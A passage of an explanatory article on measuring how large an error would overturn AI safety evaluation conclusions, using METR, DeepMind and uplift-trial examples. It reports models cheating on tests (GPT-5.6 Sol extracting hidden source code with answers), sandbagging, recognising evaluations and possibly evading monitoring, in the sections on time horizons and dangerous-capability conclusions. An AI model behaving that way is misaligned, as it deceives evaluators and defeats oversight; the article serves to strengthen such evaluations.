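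In the article for METR, the author argues that such errors wouldn't change the long-run trend much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The arithmetic supports this. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so a fourfold error that builds up evenly over the whole range removes only 2 of them and lengthens the doubling time by 18%. The argument is weaker for recent progress, because measuring it depends on the longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author, pointed out that most of these have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

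ErnestScribbler reran the trend treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

By contrast, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

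A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These horizons are far below the benchmark figures, but they double about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon from the same curves barely grows, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, because each curve has only two points and there were no tasks under two hours. Naam's claim about growth also concerns 80% success. A large constant factor may therefore describe the error fairly well at 50% but poorly at 80%, so a forecaster needs to choose the success rate before estimating the delay.

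Longer tasks would help to settle this. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A trend measured on tasks that a computer can check may therefore have a different error from one measured on open-ended research. Longer tasks also need human completion times, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that their difficulty for AI may not keep increasing with length at the same rate.

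### When the doubtful choice is a rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

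| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and regards all results above 16 hours with this suite as unreliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. The ranking is also uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts the model about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two rules would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

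Discarding the cheating attempts is enough to raise the estimated horizon above 40 hours. It would therefore be misleading to use only the first row, conclude that the horizon is below 40 hours, and report a breakdown factor of 40/11.3, or 3.5, before sampling error.

A rule has no magnitude, but an evaluator can sometimes restate it as an assumption about a quantity. For the rule on scoring cheating attempts, that quantity is the share of those attempts in which the model would have succeeded honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes a share of 0%, counting them as successes assumes 100%, and discarding them assumes roughly the model's success rate on comparable honest attempts.

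Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 20 honest successes, 28 honest failures and 12 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 42% if those attempts are excluded, and 53% if cheating counts as success. The conclusion that it succeeds less than half the time fails if at least 10 of the 12 would have been honest successes had the model not cheated, so *M\** is 83%. The evaluator can look for evidence about the actual share by fixing the bugs that allowed the cheating and running the same tasks again. The estimate also depends on how much cheating reviewers missed. Each missed case counts as a success, so this error always makes the horizon too long.

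The right rule also depends on the conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted with a day's programming should count cheating as failure, since the work wasn't done. But that rule is the least cautious of the three for claiming that a model's ability is below a danger threshold, because a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, as METR had done, and also publish the results under the other two.

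Some modelling choices have no obvious halfway point, such as the choice between METR's usual curve and one that gives every model the same slope. For these, the evaluator can calculate *M\** under each rule that a reasonable critic might defend, and report the smallest value alongside the value for the preferred rule. For the conclusion that Opus 4.6 has a horizon above 8 hours, the breakdown factor is 1.5 with the usual curve and 1.04 with the shared slope. With private tasks only, the conclusion fails without any further error. Averaging these figures would hide that failure, and the average would depend on how many similar rules the evaluator happened to try.

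METR judged the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than any of the three horizons.

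## Conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards usually has to argue that the model can't do something dangerous. Most of the evidence is a low test score, so the argument fails if the test underestimates the model's ability. Errors that inflate the score, such as leaked questions, can't overturn the conclusion.

### Why a score may be too low

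Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and if an evaluator tests a model that refuses, the score depends on its refusals as well as its ability. An attacker who gets around the refusals will find the model more capable than the test suggested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta had tested models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests.

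An evaluator can at least count refusals. Model A scored 60% on 400 questions against a threshold of 70%, so it got 160 wrong. If 20 of those were refusals, answering them all correctly would add at most 5 points, which is less than its *M\** of 6.0. If 30 were refusals, it could gain 7.5 points, so the evaluator would need to test a version that doesn't refuse.

Weak prompts and missing tools are harder to account for, because a wrong answer doesn't show what the model would have done with a better prompt or the missing tools. Bowen and colleagues conclude that evaluations can give only a lower bound on risk, since testers can't always bring out a model's full capabilities.

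A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave differently because it recognizes the test. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. Recognizing a test makes the score harder to trust, though it doesn't mean the model will do worse. The usual evidence for a bound is also weaker, because the gains that better prompts brought to earlier models are a poor guide to a model that withholds answers whatever the prompt.

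### The gap that a conclusion can survive

The elicitation gap includes whatever a model could gain from a better prompt, better tools or further training. *M\** is the size of the gap at which the conclusion fails.

How much a model "could" gain depends on who is using it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and requires testers who are more skilled than the average novice and at least as well resourced. A government laboratory could probably get more out of the same model. *M\** would be 6.0 points for both, but the evaluator would need a higher bound on the possible gain for the laboratory.

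Many dangerous-capability tests are so hard that the model never succeeds. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is obviously wrong, since the next attempt might work. A model with a success rate of *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the *p* at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

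Suppose the danger threshold is a 10% success rate. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 13.9%, so the conclusion fails even if the elicitation was perfect. The table shows what happens with more attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | *M\** in points | *M\** as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.5 | 6.7 |
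| 500 | 0.6% | 9.4 | 16.7 |

If better prompting could triple the success rate, 50 failures aren't enough to support the conclusion, but 200 are. Multiplying the success rate by a factor is a bad way to measure the effect of a missing tool, though. A model that can't do a task without a search engine might succeed 40% of the time with one, and no number of failures without the search engine would reveal this.

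### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below each of its Critical Capability Levels, the levels it considers dangerous, as a safety buffer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used these thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular tests will stay below the critical level.

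The buffer therefore has to cover progress between tests, and only what is left can cover other errors. Suppose the dangerous level is 70%, the alert threshold is 62%, and a model scores just under 62% on 400 questions. Sampling error takes up 4.0 of the 8 points, so *M\** is about 4.0 for the model as it is today. If its successors could gain 3 points before the next test, only 1.0 point remains for an elicitation gap. With 4,000 questions, 3.7 points would remain. If a developer reports an 8-point buffer without saying what it covers, readers may count the same points twice, once for future progress and once for poor elicitation.

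Earlier frameworks expressed these distances in months or in *effective compute*, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

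These units are convenient for planning because a developer knows roughly how much computation it is about to use. Comparing them with an elicitation gap requires converting them into score points. If the score rises by 2 points each time effective compute doubles, a sixfold increase raises it by 5.2 points, and an elicitation gap of 6 points is equivalent to three doublings, or an eightfold increase. The conversion rate is an assumption too, and it may not hold for the next model. A better prompt can also raise the score without additional training.

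Clymer and colleagues give an example in which the margin for error is naturally measured in months. A hypothetical developer relies on safeguards to stop people from misusing a dangerous model, and promises to fix or restrict the model within one month if the safeguards stop working. In a simulation with illustrative inputs, a method that bypasses every safeguard suddenly appears, and the risk takes three months to reach the limit. The response could therefore take up to three times as long as promised before the conclusion fails. The simulation assumes that news of the method doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse. If it did, there would be less time to respond.

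### Margins in company frameworks and European rules

Calculating *M\** requires a numerical threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies' thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so nobody can calculate how many points a model is from reaching them.

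*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty about risks and safeguards. Readers can check whether a margin is adequate only if the developer states how large the margin is and how large an error it has to cover.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that the companies also set different kinds of threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks. A conclusion about expected harm depends on estimates of both the model's ability and the harm that people would do with it, and a large enough error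 in either estimate could overturn the conclusion. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold.

Developers can still use numbers internally. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe DeepMind's approach of matching each capability threshold to a measurable score on its tests. Anyone with the score, the cutoff and the number of questions could calculate an *M\** for "the model scores below the cutoff". This *M\** wouldn't show whether the cutoff is in the right place. If the cutoff is 70% but models become dangerous at 65%, model A's *M\** falls from 6.0 points to 1.0.

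The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring developers to report a breakdown magnitude. When developers decide that a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as under-elicitation. They must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. "An elicitation gap of 6 points or more" would be a precise answer. But the Code doesn't set a unit or a minimum size for the margin, so a developer might answer only "a major advance in prompting".

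### The assumptions behind METR's GPT-5 assessment

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. It listed the assumptions its conclusion relied on and asked OpenAI to confirm them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't strategically underperforming. It also found many cases of cheating.

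METR's public report left out some details of the checklist and its exact wording. Lucas Sato, commenting for METR, said that none of the omissions affected its conclusions. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published its key assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's answers. One assumption was that training hadn't given the model an incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

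Readers can at least see what such a conclusion depends on. But an assurance only makes it less likely that an assumption is false, and doesn't show how large a failure the conclusion could survive. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that something in training suppressed model A's score, and lowers this to 1% after the developer denies it. If suppression would have lowered the score by 20 points, the denial matters a lot, because suppression would make the conclusion wrong. The conclusion would hold even without the denial if suppression could have lowered the score by at most 3 points. An evaluator who knows *M\** can instead ask whether anything in training could have lowered the score by 6 points or more.

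METR also treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's benchmark results as a rough upper bound on its real-world ability, because AI agents rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. If model A would score 4 points lower on real tasks than on test tasks, a conclusion about real tasks could still hold with a gap of about 10 points instead of 6. The extra 4 points are only as reliable as the evidence that the model does worse on real tasks, and an attacker may be able to avoid that drop by choosing tasks that resemble the test.

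Outsiders can't check every assurance. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether further training was making models better behaved or only better at evading the monitoring system, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### A safety case without a sensitivity analysis

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model could do this only if it had both stealth on the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

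Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case. They point out that if the model underperformed on purpose, its results are only a lower bound on its abilities. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found that it gave no argument for ruling it out, applied no technique to counter it, and presented no sensitivity analysis. The problem is partly circular, because a model with enough awareness to scheme might also have enough to fail the tests on purpose.

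One way to do the missing analysis is to let *M* be the share of its potential successes that the model throws away. If the true success rate is θ, the test shows θ(1 − *M*). The conclusion fails when the upper limit on the observed rate, divided by 1 − *M*, reaches the threshold, so

$$M^* = 1 - \frac{\text{upper limit on the observed rate}}{\text{threshold}}$$

For model A, the upper limit is 64.0% and the threshold is 70%, which gives an *M\** of 8.5%. The conclusion fails if the model deliberately gave wrong answers to more than about one in twelve of the questions it could answer. For a model that scored 10% on the same test, that share would have to be 82%. A conclusion based on a very low score therefore holds even if the model occasionally underperforms. But a low score can't rule out a model that fails everything on purpose, since such a model scores zero whatever its ability. The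 evaluator needs other evidence to rule that out, such as METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning.

The reviewers also found less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, namely whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. This can make a large difference. If a model fails eleven independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tests it could pass is 24%. If it fails three, the limit is 63%. (These figures aren't DeepMind's results.)

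They also object that DeepMind mainly evaluated the model alone and in single sessions, while a model in use may have tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and documents that describe its surroundings. Any ability that comes from these is part of the elicitation gap.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. They praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and they regarded the shortcomings as typical of the field.

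### Uplift in a biology laboratory

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people instead of testing what it knows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

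In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making people much less likely to finish, or almost three times as likely.

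After the results were in, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. It estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evaluator might conclude that this *uplift* is below some limit. Because uplift is a ratio, the natural way to measure the error is by the factor by which the upper end of the interval is too low.

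| Conclusion | Does the interval support it? | Factor that overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift per task is below 2 times | No | None needed |
| Uplift per task is below 3 times | Yes | 1.15 |
| Uplift per task is below 5 times | Yes | 1.9 |

The conclusion that uplift is below 2 times fails even if every assumption holds. "Below 3 times" fails if the true upper limit is 15% higher than the reported one. If the evaluator had planned to put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, the limit would be about 2.4, assuming that the logarithm of uplift is roughly normal. "Below 2 times" would still fail, but "below 3 times" would fail only if the true limit were about 1.3 times that figure.

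A factor of 1.15 can easily arise. Suppose some people in the AI group hardly used the AI and did no better than those without it. The measured uplift is then an average over users and non-users. If the upper limit on this average is 2.62, the limit for actual users reaches 3 once 19% of the group are non-users. Similarly, if 7% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway, a true uplift of 3 would appear as 2.62. Evaluators could use records of what the participants did to check whether either percentage is realistic.

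Whether uplift is measured for one step or the whole procedure also matters. If a procedure has three steps and AI makes each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole procedure becomes 2.7 times as likely to succeed, as long as success at one step doesn't affect the others. Uplift per step would have to stay below 1.44 times to keep uplift for the whole procedure below 3 times. The completion rates in the trial show no sign of such a large effect, but only nine people finished.

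The most doubtful assumption is that the result applies to newer models. An evaluator could compare old and new models on written biology tests, but researchers know little about how such scores translate into laboratory performance, which is why Hong and colleagues ran their trial. A model that scores 20% higher might provide no additional uplift, or much more than 15%, the largest increase for which the conclusion still holds.

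### The cost of too much caution

An evaluator can make almost any safety conclusion fail by choosing a large enough bound. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If many warnings are false, people may ignore a correct one. Restrictions can also keep useful capabilities from legitimate users, such as university researchers who study viruses.

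The effects of cautious choices on a risk estimate multiply. In the example safety case, the testers are more skilled than the average novice, can attempt the easiest requests first, and can submit answers repeatedly without penalty. A real attacker would usually have none of these advantages. Suppose an evaluation includes five such choices, and each multiplies the estimated risk by 1.5. Together they overstate the risk by a factor of 7.6, so a system with a fifth of the maximum acceptable risk would appear to have 1.5 times the maximum.

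The evaluator can also calculate a breakdown magnitude for that warning. An estimate of 1.5 times the limit is a false alarm if the evaluation overstates the risk by a factor of 1.5 or more, and any one of the five choices would be enough to cause this. Clymer and colleagues describe ways to make their assumptions more realistic, such as working out the order in which a real attacker would need the answers, but this takes more work than assuming the worst.

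Better elicitation can also reduce the need for caution. With 400 questions and a bound of 9 points on the elicitation gap, a model must score below about 57% to count as safely under the 70% threshold. If the evaluator spends more time on prompts and tools and can then defend a bound of 3 points, the cutoff rises to 63%. A model that scores 60% even after this extra work could go without the additional safeguards.

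## Combining assumptions and writing the report

So far, each *M\** has come from letting one assumption fail while the others hold. Model A scored 60% on 400 questions, and the conclusion that it is below 70% has an *M\** of 6.0 points for an elicitation gap. *M\** is also 6.0 points for grading bias, because a grader who rejects right answers lowers the score just as a bad prompt does. If each error were 3.5 points, they would add up to 7 points and the conclusion would fail, which a reader could miss because each error is below its own *M\**.

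### The breakdown frontier

Model A's score is 10 points from the threshold, and allowing for sampling error reduces that margin to 5.97 points. The conclusion therefore holds as long as the grading bias and the elicitation gap add up to less than 5.97 points.

The *breakdown frontier* is the boundary between the combinations of errors under which the conclusion holds and those that overturn it. On a graph with grading bias on the horizontal axis and the elicitation gap on the vertical axis, the frontier in this example is a straight line from 6.0 on one axis to 6.0 on the other. Masten and Poirier call the area below it the *robust region*. The two separate values of *M\** are only the ends of the line. The conclusion can fail even when each error is below 6.0 points, because half of the square defined by those two limits lies beyond the frontier.

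The problem gets worse with more assumptions:

| Doubtful assumptions | Largest error if all are equal (points) | Share of combinations with every error below 6.0 that the conclusion survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8% |

(The last column counts every combination equally, so it isn't a probability.)

The two errors can have different units. For example, an evaluator could measure the grader's error as the share of correct answers it rejects. If elicitation was perfect, the conclusion fails when that share reaches 8.5%. If the grader rejects 5%, the elicitation gap has to stay below 2.6 points. The frontier is now slightly curved. The first percentage point of rejected answers uses up about 0.65 points of elicitation gap, and the last uses up about 0.76. Masten and Poirier compare such exchange rates to kilometers per hour, which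 are useful even though distance and time have no common unit.

Sometimes one assumption doesn't matter. Leaked questions, for example, only inflate model A's score. If the vertical axis showed leakage instead of the elicitation gap, the frontier would be a vertical line at 6.0 points of grading bias.

### Estimating a frontier from data

Masten and Poirier demonstrate their method on a survey of young men in northern Uganda, where a rebel group had abducted many of them and made them fight. One conclusion they consider is that at least half of the men would earn more if they had not been abducted. It depends on two assumptions.

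The first assumption is that, among men of similar age and household size, chance decided who was abducted. Former rebel leaders said they raided whatever homesteads they came across. Masten and Poirier measure how far this assumption fails by *c*, the largest possible difference between a man's probability of escaping abduction and the average for similar men. If 36% of a group escaped and *c* is 0.1, the probability for men in that group with any particular earning power lies between 26% and 46%.

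The second assumption is *rank invariance*, which means a man's place in the order of earnings would be the same with or without abduction. It is necessary because nobody can observe both wages for the same man. For example, three men might earn 2, 3 and 4 without abduction, and the wages after abduction might be 1, 2 and 3. If the order stays the same, abduction lowers all three men's wages. But if the man who would have earned 4 now earns 1, and the other two still earn 2 and 3, only one man loses. Masten and Poirier let rank invariance fail for a share *t* of the population.

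For each *c*, they use the survey to calculate two figures. *P*<sub>same</sub> is the lowest possible share of men who would earn more without abduction if rank invariance holds for everyone, and *P*<sub>any</sub> is the lowest possible share if it may fail for everyone. With rank invariance failing for a share *t*, the lowest possible share is a weighted average of the two. Setting it equal to one half gives the frontier:

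$$t = \frac{P_{\text{same}} - 0.5}{P_{\text{same}} - P_{\text{any}}}$$

For a population like the three men, with *c* at zero, *P*<sub>same</sub> is 1 and *P*<sub>any</sub> is 1/3, so *t* is 0.75, meaning the conclusion holds if rank invariance fails for up to three quarters of the population. For the conclusion that abduction lowers *average* earnings, the frontier is vertical, because rearranging the same wages among the men doesn't change the average.

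The estimated frontier has sampling error, since it comes from only 448 men. Masten and Poirier use a modified bootstrap to draw a confidence band. The ordinary bootstrap isn't reliable here because the formulas contain minimums and maximums that can switch abruptly from one term to another. The band is one-sided and lies below the estimate. In about 95% of samples, the whole band lies on or below the true frontier, so the conclusion holds for every combination below the band.

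The band has only a lower edge because the two mistakes have different consequences. If researchers draw the frontier too high, they will claim that the conclusion survives failures that would overturn it. If they draw it too low, they only claim less robustness than they could have. Masten and Poirier note that an upper band would suit someone who wants to show when the conclusion can't be drawn, such as the other side in a debate.

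For model A, the estimated frontier runs from 10 points on one axis to 10 on the other, and the lower band is the line from 6.0 to 6.0. The lower edge of a two-sided band would run from 5.2 to 5.2, because half of the 5% chance of error would go to an upper edge that the evaluator doesn't need.

In the Ugandan data, sufficiently weak conclusions held when both assumptions failed together. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to failures of rank invariance, but not necessarily to failures of random abduction.

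The data may also rule out part of the graph. Huang and Neri recommend that studies of monetary policy report a frontier, but only after using the data to limit how good the stand-in variables could be. In their application, the data implied that at least one stand-in was contaminated. Similarly, if an audit shows that model A's grader lowered the score by at least 1 point, perfect grading is ruled out, and the elicitation gap has to stay below 5.0 points for the conclusion to hold.

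### Worst cases that are unlikely to happen

A frontier shows which combinations of failed assumptions would overturn the conclusion, but some of those combinations may never occur. Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* that a search for the smallest damaging failure often finds an unrealistic one. They also warn that changing one assumption at a time can be misleading, because real failures tend to happen together.

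Dhawan and colleagues' main example compares two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, by how often patients lose at least 5% of their weight. The data come from Reddit posts, and the people who post there may not be typical patients, so they searched for the smallest change in the mix of patients that would reverse the choice of drug. They found a population in which many people had low blood sugar and high weight. In an American health survey, the most common combination among people with diabetes was low blood sugar and *low* weight.

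The search becomes less useful as more things can vary. In a simulation with eight yes-or-no characteristics, Dhawan and colleagues let between one and seven of them shift. They used the s-value, which is close to 1 when a tiny shift can overturn the finding. As more characteristics could shift, the s-value approached 1 for every set of characteristics, so it no longer showed which ones mattered most.

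They propose an average instead of a worst case. The researcher first chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the ways in which the assumption could fail. A computer then draws failures from the prior, keeps those that reverse the decision, and averages their closeness to the original assumption:

$$BSV = \mathbb{E}\left[\,e^{-D} \mid \text{the decision is reversed}\,\right]$$

*D* is the size of the failure, and BSV stands for *Bayesian Sensitivity Value*. The BSV is an average, so it can't be higher than the worst-case value.

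A low BSV is easily mistaken for evidence that a decision is robust. When both blood sugar and weight could shift, the worst-case value was 0.66 and the BSV was only 0.09, yet almost every population drawn from the prior reversed the decision. The BSV was low because these populations, though realistic, were very different from the Reddit users. The worst-case search had therefore picked an unlikely population, but it correctly showed that the choice of drug might not hold up. Dhawan and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of reversal beside the BSV, and for most decisions that probability is more useful.

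Both figures depend on the prior. Dhawan and colleagues could base the prior for the mix of patients on medical records, but they had no such data for unrecorded differences between the patients on each drug, so they chose that distribution themselves. They acknowledge that the BSV will mislead if the prior is wrong. They also analyze each type of assumption separately and leave combinations of different types to later work, so their method doesn't yet replace a frontier.

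Combining assumptions requires a *joint* prior, which also describes how the errors go together. Suppose model A's grading bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 points, and its elicitation gap anything from 0 to 6. These ranges are made up. The chance that the errors add up to more than 5.97 points depends heavily on the link between them:

| How the two errors are related | Chance that they total more than 5.97 points |
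|---|---|
| Each is always at the same point in its range | 34% |
| Independent | 25% |
| One is high exactly when the other is low | 1% |

The first row might apply if a better prompt leads the model to write longer answers that the grader often rejects. Few evaluators could say which row is closest to the truth, though they might have good evidence about each error separately. The worst case, an error of 9 points, is the same in all three rows, and evaluators need only the two ranges to calculate it.

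Dhawan and colleagues advise using both approaches and documenting how the prior was built. For an AI evaluation, it makes sense to report the frontier first, because people can use it even if they disagree about the prior. The evaluator can then add a probability of failure if there is enough evidence to support one.

### What the report should contain

The table is a report for model A. The bounds in it are invented for illustration and would need real evidence.

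| Entry | Model A |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model would answer fewer than 70% of such questions correctly |
| Assumptions | The grader accepts every right answer, and no better prompt or tool would raise the score |
| Unit and direction of *M* | Score points; both errors make the score too low |
| *M\**, with sampling error | 6.0 points for either error alone or for the two added together, at 95% confidence |
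| Upper limit on the true score, by total error | 64.0% with no error, 66.0% at 2 points, 68.0% at 4, 70.0% at 6.0, 72.0% at 8 |
| Bounds and their source | Grading bias: 2 points, from an expert audit (illustrative). Elicitation gap: 5 points, from gains on earlier models (illustrative) |
| Decision rule, fixed in advance | If the bounds add up to *M\** or more, the developer adds the safeguards |
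| Result | The bounds add up to 7 points, so the conclusion isn't supported and the developer adds the safeguards |

Both bounds are below 6.0, so an evaluator who compared each one separately with its *M\** would have cleared the model.

The row of upper limits replaces the plot of the interval against *M*. A full report should include the plot so that readers who think the bounds are too high or too low can find the result for a different total. If the errors have different units, a graph of the frontier with the bounds marked on it serves the same purpose.

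The decision rule also needs to be specific. Readers can't tell from "We will interpret the result with caution" whether the developer will release the model. If the developer would rather collect more evidence before adding safeguards, it should state in the plan what kind and how much.

The report also helps the evaluator plan. If the score and bounds stayed the same, a test with about 725 questions would have been large enough to support the conclusion. A cheaper option would be for experts to recheck all 160 answers that the grader marked wrong. If they found no more than 3 mistakes, the corrected score would still leave room for an elicitation gap of 5 points. (This assumes that the experts themselves make no errors.)

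If the two bounds and the limit on the score each have a 5% chance of error, the conclusion has only an 85% guarantee. Dividing a total error chance of 5% equally among the three brings the guarantee back to 95%, but reduces *M\** to 4.8 points and may raise the bounds.

### What an existing checklist asks

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and compiled a checklist for reporting AI evaluations. One item covers which assumptions the statistical inference relies on, how the evaluator checked them, and the question "how would violations change interpretation". Other items cover sensitivity analyses, conclusions tied to criteria set in advance, and the outcomes that would trigger specific actions.

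Nearly everything in model A's report would fit under one of these items, but none of them requires a magnitude. An evaluator could answer the item on assumptions with "if the prompt was poor, the true score may be higher", which is true of almost any test. Readers can compare "the conclusion fails if the errors total 6.0 points" with their own view of the prompt and the grader. However, the checklist covers much that an *M\** can't, such as who built the test and whether its questions measure the right ability.

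Published results often omit even basic information. Reuel and colleagues applied part of their framework to about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. Without the prompt and other settings, outsiders can't judge how large the elicitation gap might be.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported results. When several had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an *M\** of a few points is large, because changing who runs the test can shift the result by that much.

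Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. This is a reason to keep the report on *M\** short and to have the software that computes the score also compute the limits and draw the plot, though the evaluator still has to supply the bounds.

### Medicine's experience with the E-value

Medical researchers have already tried to make a breakdown magnitude routine. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the *E-value* for studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't, without assigning them at random. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor, such as diet, must have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives the formula for a risk ratio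 *RR* above 1:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

If treated people have twice the risk of an illness, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41.

The E-value is one point on a breakdown frontier. If the factor's risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome are *x* and *y*, the largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is *xy*/(*x* + *y* − 1). This equals 2 when both are 3.41, when one is 3 and the other is 4, or when one is 2.5 and the other is 6. A factor can therefore explain away the result even if one of its associations is weaker than the E-value, as long as the other is strong enough to compensate.

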